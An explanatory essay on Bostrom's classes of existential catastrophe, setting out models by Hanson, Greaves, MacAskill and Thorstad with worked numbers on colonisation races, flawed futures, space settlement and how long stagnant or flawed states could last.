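In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out in more detail how competition could waste resources. He models a wave of colonisation in which craft called seeds travel between oases, places such as stars that have useful resources. Each seed that lands at an unoccupied oasis starts a colony, which grows and sends out more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an unoccupied oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that colonies act independently, that their values vary or can change, and that the wave has been spreading long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

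If a colony launches N seeds, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average, its expected number of successors at free oases is

G = N / A

At the front of the wave, competition pushes G down to 1. Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, giving it a thousand successors. A rival could accept far fewer successors in exchange for speed, by launching sooner or by building fewer, faster seeds, and its descendants would reach the next oases first. Another rival could then outrun them in the same way, and this can continue until each colony averages only one successor. The colonists at the front then turn the resources they gather into seeds, nearly all of which are lost on the way.

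Sturdy seeds become extremely valuable under these conditions. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. Colonists who would rather stay and build a lasting civilisation fall behind, so their values become rare at the front. Those who fall behind by accident but keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up.

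Bostrom cites this race as something that could make a realisation ephemeral, but Hanson's model only partly supports him. Hanson's colonists leave behind resources that cannot support rapid growth, which he compares to a wildfire consuming the kindling and leaving the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He uses this to explain how such a wave could have passed through our part of the universe and left so much starlight and matter unused. Slower colonists with better values might later make good use of what remains, and the loss would then be neither total nor beyond remedy. Hanson admits that he has given little thought to such slower waves.

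Patient colonists might also avoid most of the waste. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with good lives could expand as fast as its rivals and start creating those lives only once no free oases were left within reach. Its seeds would have to carry instructions for this later stage. If the instructions slowed the seeds by one part in a billion, they would be only five light years behind after travelling five billion light years. The lag could not grow without limit, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The plan would work only if the instructions survived billions of years of copying without the kind of change in values that Hanson's model allows.

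Selection also needs many generations to have a strong effect. *Space races*, a paper from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances, and that colonists who crossed much longer distances at a time would go through few. Hanson later put more weight on coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that how our descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. This is close to Bostrom's worry about missing the last chance to form a singleton.

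A singleton also has its own dangers. Bostrom notes that a country which adopts a ruinous economic system today may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and more successful societies can serve as a model for reform. A singleton would lack these protections, so if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. A good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. Still, measures that protect against an ephemeral realisation could make an unconsummated one more likely. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that our civilisation will eventually form a singleton.

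### Who decides that a future is flawed?

Extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, but to call a mature civilisation flawed, one has to know how much value it realises and how much it could have realised. Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative concept, and he compares it to the concept of democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some other cases cannot be classified without making a value judgement.

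As a result, people can agree that every flawed realisation is terrible but disagree about which outcomes count as one. In the dispute about plateaus, by contrast, Cremer and Kemp can agree with Bostrom that a contented world has plateaued but disagree about how bad that is. Greaves considers both kinds of disagreement and thinks neither is clearly better for useful discussion.

In one hypothetical future, 10^52 software minds use all the energy within reach. They are nearly identical and have lives of normal length, and a caretaker system makes every important decision for them. One in a million suffers terribly for its whole life, the others are mildly happy, and nobody can change the arrangement.

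A total utilitarian would add up the happiness and subtract the suffering. If the same energy could have supported equally many minds that were a hundred times as happy, this future realises about 1 per cent of what was possible and is dismally flawed. But if each of those happier minds would have needed a hundred times as much energy, they would have produced no more happiness in total, and this future is close to the best possible. Subtracting the suffering lowers the total by only 0.1 per cent, even if each miserable life cancels out a thousand mildly happy ones.

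Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering would care most about the 10^46 miserable lives. On the strictest such views, no amount of mild happiness could make up for them, and an empty universe would be better. Without those lives, the same person might find little wrong with this future, since nobody suffers from being only mildly happy.

A person who values diversity or autonomy would condemn it in either case, because the minds are all alike and decide nothing important for themselves, even if they are ecstatic. All three people could know the same facts and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

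Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he thinks there would still be a potentially serious existential risk, because humanity might choose a future that seemed the most desirable at the time but was dismally flawed.

Bostrom therefore extends existential risk to cover uncertainty about values. He gives the example of an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other significant effects. If we are unsure whether the loss is bad in itself, but sure that it isn't good, we have reason to prefer that it not happen. In the same way, he would count a fully predictable outcome as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it would in fact not be bad at all.

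The biodiversity case is unusually easy because the event has no possible benefit. The 10^52 software minds are harder, since their future might be nearly the best possible or one of the worst. Knowing that we are unsure which is not enough to decide whether to prefer that future. Bostrom says we should take moral uncertainty into account but considers exactly how to do so an open question.

### How much must be lost?

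Even people who agree about values need to decide how small "a small part" is. Greaves gives a formula that uses extinction as the yardstick. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E_C[V] is its expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would remove, and α is a large fraction below 1. Greaves says α might be 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is desirable here because the concept is vague.

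Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, the future we now expect 100, and the best attainable future 1,000. Humanity then hands control to machines that waste most resources but reserve enough for some happy lives, and the expected value of the future falls to 30. This loss is 70 per cent of the loss that extinction would cause, so it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. The table compares this case with three others, includes the results under Bostrom's definition, and assumes that each outcome is permanent.

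| Outcome | Expected value | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? | Share of the best attainable future | Flawed realisation under Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| Machines that reserve some resources for happy lives | 30 | Yes | No | 3% | Yes |
| A pleasant but mediocre civilisation | 95 | No | No | 9.5% | Probably |
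| A good civilisation | 600 | No | No | 60% | No |

Greaves and Bostrom assess the mediocre civilisation differently because Greaves measures the loss from the future we now expect, and Bostrom from the future we could have had. On Greaves's measure, a poor outcome that is already nearly certain takes away very little expected value when it arrives. Greaves points out that escaping such an outcome could still be an "existential eucatastrophe", a term coined by Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

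Greaves's approach also clarifies what "irremediably" might require. In one of her examples, a global dictatorship will last until humanity dies out unless someone overthrows it, which has about a 1 per cent chance of happening. If overthrowing it would restore a value of 100 and the future is otherwise worthless, the expected value is 1, and the takeover is a catastrophe on either threshold. She argues that such a small chance of escape should not disqualify the takeover. Under Bostrom's wording, one would first have to decide whether a remedy with a 1 per cent chance of success is feasible.

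Bad news can also lower expectations without doing any damage. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and people go on hoping to overthrow it until they find out. Greaves would prefer to count the takeover rather than the discovery as the catastrophe. She therefore prefers to calculate E_C[V] from what C would cause, leaving out what it would merely reveal. This suits flawed realisation well, since the decisive mistake may come long before anyone notices it.

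### Could most good futures be flawed?

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, published essays arguing that humanity may well miss most of the attainable value even if it survives. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a future of near-zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. Their product is approximately the expected value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that Surviving is closer to its maximum than Flourishing is.

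Suppose that Surviving is 75 per cent and Flourishing is 15 per cent of the value of the best future. The expected value is then 11.25 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 15 per cent, but doubling Flourishing would raise it to 22.5 per cent. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, concludes that work on the two problems has roughly the same priority. He thinks Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable.

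The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares reaching a near-best future, or eutopia, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The island might be so big that society would reach it without aiming for it. If it is small, society might still get there because most people converge on the right moral view, or because those who hold that view can compromise with everyone else. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the island is not so big, and a companion essay examines convergence and compromise.

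One of their arguments models the value of a future as the product of many factors, each greater than zero and no greater than one. If ten factors each score 0.8, the product is only 0.11, so a civilisation could do fairly well in every respect and still miss nearly nine-tenths of the possible value. If the factors were averaged instead, the same civilisation would score 0.8. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that a shortfall in one respect reduces the value of everything else. This is plausible for some factors. For example, great wealth is worth little if nobody is conscious. It is less clear that poor art would reduce the value of good health.

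If the argument is right, a yes/no category is a poor way to sort these futures. Bostrom's definition would put a civilisation that realises 11 per cent of the possible value in the same class as one that realises a billionth of it, provided that neither can improve. Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for futures with close to zero value, which puts the civilisation at 11 per cent in the same class as one that realises 90 per cent.

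The same problem affects maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. With Surviving at 75 per cent and Flourishing at 15 per cent, as before, raising Flourishing by one percentage point adds five times as much expected value as raising Surviving by one point. Yet if only near-zero futures are catastrophes, maxipok favours raising Surviving. If the civilisation at 11 per cent also counts as a catastrophe, maxipok gives us a reason to lift it above the threshold, but no reason to make smaller improvements. Bostrom claims only that maxipok is a useful rule of thumb, and he argued for it by comparing existential safety with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The Forethought essays compare existential safety with other attempts to influence the very long term, over which its advantage is much less obvious.

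The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that mediocrity matters only if it is permanent. A civilisation with an average start could spend millions of years improving itself, and its members would probably understand ethics better than we do. If so, we can help most by avoiding mistakes that they could not undo, in line with maxipok. The reply is weaker if later generations would not want to improve their civilisation, or if rivals would block any improvement. People trying to raise Flourishing now would also need to know what works, and in a comment under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an author concedes that tractability is still unclear.

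*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the EA Forum, criticises the product model. It argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one (two hundred factors at 0.8 give about 4 × 10^-20), so improving the future could be astronomically more important than ensuring survival. The response presents this as an implication that MacAskill understates. This seems at least as much a reason to distrust the model, because the result changes by many orders of magnitude with the number of factors and there is no evident way to count them. The response also objects that the model cannot represent futures of negative value, which it says are easy to produce.

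### Futures of astronomical suffering

Bostrom's definition covers futures of negative value but does not distinguish them from futures with no value. A mature civilisation that permanently ran vast numbers of tortured minds would realise less than a small part of the attainable value, so it belongs in the same class as a world of unconscious machines. Bostrom notes that under some theories there are states much worse than death, and that one could extend his scale of severity to include "hellish" outcomes, but he does not explore this possibility.

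Other writers use the term "suffering catastrophe" for an event that causes suffering on an astronomical scale, usually meaning vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes partly overlap. The permanently tortured minds belong to both categories, and so might a civilisation that spread wildlife to countless planets without ever recognising the animals' suffering as a problem. A wealthy world of unconscious machines is only an existential catastrophe, since nobody in it suffers.

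A suffering catastrophe might also leave humanity's potential intact. Suppose a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say humanity had fulfilled its potential, while someone with a suffering-focused ethics could call the same outcome an existential catastrophe. If the second person thought humanity could fulfil its potential only by nearly abolishing suffering, they would count every suffering catastrophe as an existential catastrophe.

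A third circle contains global catastrophes, loosely defined as disasters that seriously damage human well-being worldwide. A flawed realisation could lie outside it, because unconscious machines might take over gradually while the economy booms and no year has an unusual number of deaths.

Suffering can also be astronomical but brief. In an example that Greaves admits is unrealistic, a powerful sadist spends this century creating an enormous number of people whose lives are unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the expected value of the future falls by as much as it would if humanity went extinct, so under her formula the episode is an existential catastrophe. But it is not a flawed realisation, because humanity's later prospects are as good as before. Greaves says one could exclude such cases by requiring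 the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom does.

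## Subsequent ruination: loss after a good start

A civilisation can avoid plateauing and flawed realisation and still suffer subsequent ruination, in which later developments permanently destroy its good prospects. Bostrom sets a low standard for "good", requiring only that the initial setup is not dismally and irremediably flawed.

Bostrom includes this class "for completeness" and gives it only a few paragraphs, but his scheme would have a gap without it. If aliens destroyed humanity a million years after a good start, the loss would not fit his other three classes, because humanity would not have died out before maturity, stagnated or reached maturity badly. Ruination could also happen without killing anyone, for example if a wise government gradually became a tyranny that nobody could remove, even though nothing in its origins made this likely.

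A future that ends in heat death, when the universe has no usable energy left, can still be an existential success, because potential covers only what was feasible and no civilisation could last for ever. A civilisation that wasted everything until then would have failed because of the waste, not the physics.

Suppose instead that hostile aliens destroy humanity after it realises 60 per cent of its potential. This fits the definition of subsequent ruination, because humanity loses its remaining prospects, but humanity has also achieved as much as Bostrom seems to require for success. He makes this allowance only for physical limits, but it seems sensible to extend it to other causes. Otherwise the same achievement would count as a success or a catastrophe depending on what happened afterwards.

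### Built-in decline or bad luck

An ephemeral realisation also begins well and ends badly, but the way humanity reached maturity makes the bad ending inevitable, for instance by leaving rival powers that nobody can reunite. In subsequent ruination, humanity reached maturity in a sound way, and the later failure might not have happened.

"Doomed" suggests that ruin is certain, whereas a real civilisation would have some chance of escaping it. Three civilisations that have just reached maturity might, for example, have a 99, 50 and 1 per cent chance of later ruin. If escaping ruin yields a value of 100 and ruin yields almost nothing, their expected values are about 1, 50 and 99.

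If the civilisation with a 1 per cent risk falls, it has had bad luck, and its fall is subsequent ruination. The one with a 99 per cent risk could expect only a hundredth of the possible value, so it is close enough to doomed to count as an ephemeral realisation. At 50 per cent, a civilisation could still expect half the value, which is more than "a small part", so a later fall would be subsequent ruination. The class changes somewhere between 50 and 99 per cent, but Bostrom gives no figure for "a small part". If it means less than a tenth, the line is at 90 per cent, and if it means less than a quarter, the line is at 75 per cent.

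If the civilisation with a 99 per cent risk is lucky and realises its full potential, it would still count as a flawed realisation under any such line, although it lost nothing. Greaves can accept this because she judges a catastrophe by expected value, but it is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's description of an excellent state that is bound to degenerate.

The source of the danger matters as well as its size. Suppose the 99 per cent risk comes from an alien fleet that would have arrived however humanity had reached maturity. The start then did not cause the danger, and Bostrom's definition of "dismally" allows for this by comparing the value a start makes possible with the value humanity could otherwise have realised. If forming a singleton first would have reduced the risk to 1 per cent, the start was flawed. If every other route would have left the risk at 99 per cent, the later loss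 is subsequent ruination, although few people would call such prospects good.

### How small the risk must be

A danger that recurs needs a different calculation. If the risk of ruin is r in every century, the chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

| Risk of ruin per century | Expected further centuries | Chance of lasting a billion years |
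|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 99 | Practically zero |
| One in a million | About 1 million | 0.005% |
| One in 10 million | About 10 million | 37% |
| One in 100 million | About 100 million | 90% |

A constant risk makes ruin certain eventually, so the percentages for the three civilisations only make sense as the chance of ruin before most of the potential has been realised. Bostrom expects a civilisation to need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of its attainable resources. A civilisation with a risk of one in a million per century would be very safe by our standards, but it would almost certainly be ruined before it had used much of those resources.

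The same arithmetic is a reason not to save energy until the universe is colder. At a risk of one in a million per century, a civilisation has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a billion-year wait. Waiting would be worthwhile only if it made the energy more than 22,000 times as valuable.

### Safety in many colonies

Bostrom thinks the probability of subsequent ruination might be low, and perhaps extremely low if humanity gets the setup right. One reason is that once there are many self-sustaining colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot eliminate everyone. If ten colonies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that reaches every colony, adding colonies cannot bring the total risk below one in a thousand.

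*Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) quotes Ord as saying that the risks of disease, war, tyranny and bad values are correlated across planets. He considers the risks of unaligned artificial general intelligence and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated, so if either affects one planet, it will probably affect all of them.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would create an existential threat. According to The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* applies geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, to space settlement, and he concludes that settlement belongs in the same category as nuclear war. He would not attempt it for at least several centuries, if ever. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes him comparing a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Beam weapons might strike across the inner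 solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now travel between continents. Phil Torres also warns of wars between planets or even between stars, and notes that the distances would rule out a federation to keep the peace.

*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that distance would make war difficult and pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight, presumably because they have so little to do with each other, and barriers such as the Amazon may help explain why South American states have fought relatively few wars. Deudney accepts that beam weapons could not strike instantaneously across the outer solar system. One commenter on the post cites an estimate that, against a target that can react, a laser is effective only within about one light second, slightly less than the distance to the Moon. Another points out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years, and that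 settlements on less habitable planets would be more fragile than Earth.

Much of this dispute concerns neighbours within one solar system, while Bostrom's argument is strongest for colonies around many stars. A newly mature civilisation would still have only one planet and perhaps a few nearby settlements, so its first centuries could be the most dangerous. How it expands would then matter greatly. Christopher Lankhof defends settlement in *Security Among The Stars*, but he claims only that it can significantly increase security "if done right".

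Some colonies might protect themselves by cutting off contact. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that groups would leave for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and then work hard to keep out dangerous information, including hostile AI. If there were enough colonies, only a minority would need to succeed. The post also counts settlements that gave up modern technology or fell back to Neolithic conditions. These would prevent extinction, but a few Neolithic villages on a distant planet would do little to preserve the prospects of a mature civilisation.

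### Disasters that spread between stars

More colonies also provide more places where a disaster could start. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. He lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical form that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact) and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space in a lower energy state expands and destroys everything it reaches. He thinks that with enough independent actors and enough time, somebody will almost inevitably start one, unless an extremely effective system of government extends to every colony.

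Suppose there are 100,000 independent colonies, and each has a one in a million chance per century of starting such a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 per cent per century, so the whole civilisation could expect to last another nine or ten centuries. A single planet with the same one in a million chance could expect to last a million centuries. Expansion therefore lowers the risk from local disasters but raises the risk from those that spread, and its net effect depends on whether spreading disasters are possible.

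One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most of the dangers it lists either can be defended against or require shaky assumptions about physics. For example, defenders might use machines of their own against self-replicating machines. Another commenter suggests keeping backup copies of anything valuable in many places. Stone answers that nearly all the dangers either spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so the backups would be destroyed too. Only one of the dangers has to be real for his argument to work, but he has no evidence that any of them is.

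Colonists might also outrun a disaster. A further comment on Stone's post suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could reduce the risk of extinction to zero. Speed alone would not achieve this. In space that was not expanding, a bubble growing at the speed of light would take 100 years to catch a probe that had a head start of one light year and was travelling at 99 per cent of that speed. The expansion of the universe, which the same comment mentions, offers better protection, because no single disaster could reach all the settlements once they had lost causal contact with one another. Our local group of galaxies will be causally isolated from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years, and settlers bound for very distant galaxies would lose contact with one another sooner.

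### Fewer discoveries, more foresight

Bostrom's next reason is that a civilisation that has safely reached maturity has fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. In his urn metaphor, most of the balls have already been drawn. This reduces the risk of an unpleasant surprise but not the risk of misuse. By definition, a mature civilisation can quickly and easily develop almost any feasible technology, including weapons. If an easily made black ball exists, the risk that someone will use it is permanent.

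Protective technologies can be dangerous too. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Complete safety from asteroids would require the ability to deflect them, but Ord and others think research on this would be a bad idea, because the technology would also have military and mining uses that are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

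Bostrom also expects a mature civilisation to be superintelligent, or to have superintelligent advisers, and so to be better at foreseeing dangers and planning against them. He concedes that foresight is useless if no effective action is available. Vacuum decay might even be impossible to foresee, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would arrive with the first light from it. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that a bubble from a remote galaxy could reach us at any moment. Superintelligence should help more against natural dangers than against an equally intelligent enemy.

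Bostrom also considers the possibility that any civilisation that reaches maturity without becoming a singleton degenerates irreversibly. If so, a civilisation that has avoided a flawed realisation must be a singleton, so it can solve global coordination problems and act on its foresight. But if divided civilisations can also last, humanity could avoid a flawed realisation without having learned to coordinate.

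Even a singleton might not stay united as it spread. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a central government could not respond in time to a crisis in a distant colony. It could send AI monitors with every group of settlers to detect and destroy dangerous technologies. A comment on *Space settlement and the time of perils* calls this perhaps the best option, but warns that it could degenerate into tyranny. Such a tyranny would also be a form of ruin, even if the monitors kept dangerous technologies in check.

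### Aliens and simulators

Bostrom suspects that the main source of the remaining risk is an encounter with intelligent external adversaries, such as extraterrestrials or simulators. His reasons for optimism are weakest here, because a sufficiently advanced enemy might attack every colony and already have every weapon, and would not be bound by humanity's internal agreements.

Hanson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that such an encounter might happen in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, "grabby" aliens expand rapidly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. They start from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. Grabby aliens would explain this, because they will eventually fill the space in which later civilisations could have arisen. The model has three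 parameters: how steeply the rate of appearance of grabby civilisations rises over time, how common they are overall, and how fast they expand.

This is 2 million to 20 million centuries. The danger would be close to zero for millions of centuries and then concentrated around the first encounters, so a constant risk per century would describe it badly. Humanity would have a long time to prepare but would still have most of its expansion ahead of it. The model does not determine whether the aliens would be hostile, and its dates depend on the assumption that humanity's early appearance needs this kind of explanation.

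Peaceful aliens could also limit what humanity achieves by occupying most of the universe first. This would probably not be ruination, because if those galaxies were never going to be available, humanity would only be learning that its potential was smaller than it had seemed.

Simulators are beings who might be running our world as a computer simulation. They could stop it at any time, and distant colonies would be no protection, because they would be part of the same simulation. Their reasons for stopping it might also change once humanity reached maturity, because a civilisation that turned whole star systems into computers could take much more computing power to simulate than one with a few billion human brains. That is only a guess, since nobody knows what simulators would want or whether they exist. Ending the simulation before maturity would count as human extinction, and ending it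 afterwards as subsequent ruination, even if the simulators did it for the same reason.

### Does it matter in practice?

Bostrom says that in practice we need not worry about subsequent ruination, because we cannot affect what happens after maturity except by making sure that humanity reaches it with the best possible prospects. He equates this with avoiding the other three classes of catastrophe, but avoiding them does not guarantee the best prospects. A start with a 50 per cent chance of later ruin and one with a 1 per cent chance can both be free of dismal flaws, yet the second has almost twice the expected value. If people today can influence which start humanity gets, for instance by deciding whether to establish common rules before settling space, they have a practical reason to think about later ruin.

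Bostrom makes an exception for estimating the value of preventing earlier catastrophes. If a future without ruin is worth 100 and a ruined one is worth nothing, getting humanity safely to maturity is worth 99 when the chance of later ruin is 1 per cent, but only 1 when it is 99 per cent.

Thorstad builds a challenge to the priority of existential risk on a similar point. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value v, the risk r is the same in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction. If humanity survives the present century, the whole future including that century is worth v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

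fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and these two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century, far less than the astronomical value that Bostrom claims. If one instead compares reductions by the same number of percentage points, each is worth less when the assumed risk is higher.

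These figures rise if future centuries grow in value, but they rise much more for optimists about risk. If humanity settles planets in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. If value grows at the same rate, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 75 billion times as much when it is 0.02 per cent. Thorstad warns that the expansion would have to begin soon to make this much difference.

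### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the present risk is high can still defend the astronomical value of reducing it by arguing that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity will leave behind if it survives. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to s. In Thorstad's model, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

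fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the extra value expected during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the result in centuries of human life for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, with r at 20 per cent. The last row applies his formula to a risk low enough that a civilisation would have a good chance of lasting a billion years.

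| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| One in 100 million | 1.6 million | 270,000 | 36 |

If the time of perils ends when humanity reaches maturity, the risk that remains afterwards is subsequent ruination. Present efforts to reduce existential risk then have astronomical value only if humanity reaches maturity soon and is extremely safe from then on.

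Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect this. Some writers hope humanity will become wiser or more united. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's population began to act for all of humanity, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect as before. India or China, each with more than 15 per cent, would have less than seven times as many. That would not increase concern for safety enough. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and gain less from additional consumption. Under some conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country would rather leave the cost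 of global safety to others.

Thorstad thinks space settlement would help mainly against natural disasters. Ord estimates the existential risk from these at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Settlements around distant stars might also protect against engineered diseases or hostile AI, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia, so they could not end the time of perils soon. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim that colonies would make a mature civilisation safe, because subsequent ruination can begin only after a civilisation reaches maturity, however long that takes.

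Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that the danger could end sooner because AI puts civilisation under the control of a single agent, or singleton, able to manage every other risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* develops this possibility. Superintelligence would be a one-time risk rather than one that recurs every century. If humanity survived its arrival, or if it turned out to be impossible, that risk would be over. A benign singleton might then neutralise the other risks, though it would have to do so permanently.

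Another reply, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a response to Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, argues that it is enough to give some credence to a future with almost no risk, without believing that the time of perils will end. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk per century stays at 1 per cent for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it stays at one in 100 million. One should average the expected lengths of the two futures, which gives about 10 million centuries, nearly all of them from the safe possibility. Averaging the risks instead gives 0.9 per cent, which would wrongly suggest about 110 further centuries.

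In this example, the safe possibility contributes more than the dangerous one unless its probability is below about one in a million, so Thorstad has to show more than that lasting safety is unlikely. His opponents still have to justify the probability they choose. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* points out that their case now also assumes that some powerful technology could remove the risk from all other technologies. People who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to accept this assumption.

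## What could make a stagnant or flawed state permanent

A constant risk of ruin, however small, eventually ruins a good civilisation. Similarly, a research ban or repressive regime will eventually end if there is a constant chance, however small, of it ending each century. If it ends while humanity still has most of its future ahead, it is a long delay rather than an existential catastrophe.

### Why a plateau should eventually break

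Bostrom argues that a plateau is unlikely to last forever. He pictures a narrow band of technological levels between the minimum people need to survive and technological maturity. The longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity is to stay inside the band. It may rise to maturity, or fall into a collapse from which it never recovers and perhaps go extinct. He compares our situation to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, or drift through space for a very long time, but one that burns just enough fuel to hover will crash when the fuel runs out.

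To make the argument exact, let h be the escape rate, the probability per year that the state ends. If h is constant, the probability P that the state still exists changes at the rate dP/dt = −hP, so the chance of lasting T years is

P(T) = e^(−hT)

and the state lasts 1/h years on average.

| Escape rate per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
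|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in a billion | Practically certain | Practically certain | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 billion | Practically certain | Practically certain | 99.9% | 50% |

If humanity had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of escaping a stagnant or flawed state, that state would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. According to Bostrom, the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used the same annual figure for the risk of human extinction. Even 10,000 years would be too short to count as permanent, since Bostrom calls a delay of several million years brief. For the state to have an even chance of lasting ten million years, the annual chance of escape would have to be about 7 in 100 million.

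Natural disasters alone might end a plateau before then. Ord estimates natural existential risk at one in ten thousand per century, or about one in a million per year. At that rate, a civilisation that never improved its defences would last about a million years on average, even if nobody ever rebelled. But the plateau would then end in extinction or permanent collapse, and humanity would not recover its potential. Bostrom's argument that plateaus end is therefore reassuring only to the extent that they end with humanity recovering its potential.

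The argument also applies less well to a flawed realisation. A technologically mature civilisation has no higher level of technology to reach, so only a change in its politics or values could rescue it. New inventions have often upset established powers, but there would be no more of them.

### An unknown escape rate

Nobody knows the escape rate, h, of a kind of regime that has never existed, so its chance of lasting T years is an average of e^(−hT) over the possible rates, weighted by one's credence in each. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that h is 0.1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that it is practically zero. The state then has a 43 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. After that the figure hardly falls, because nearly all the remaining probability comes from the case in which h is practically zero. The low rate also dominates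 the long run in the reply to Thorstad, but here that is bad because what lasts is a stagnant or flawed state.

The result depends on how low a rate one considers. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude might spread their credence evenly across the orders of magnitude from 1 per cent a year down to one in a trillion. The chance of the state lasting a billion years would then be about 27 per cent. If the range stopped at one in 100 million, the chance would be about one in three million. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes permanence plausible only for someone who already has a reason to take extremely low rates seriously.

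Bostrom also argues that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may well be greater, and most of the risk may come from that possibility. The same caution applies to his claim that plateaus break. Even if the calculated chance of a permanent plateau were practically zero, that would not justify being practically certain that the plateau will end.

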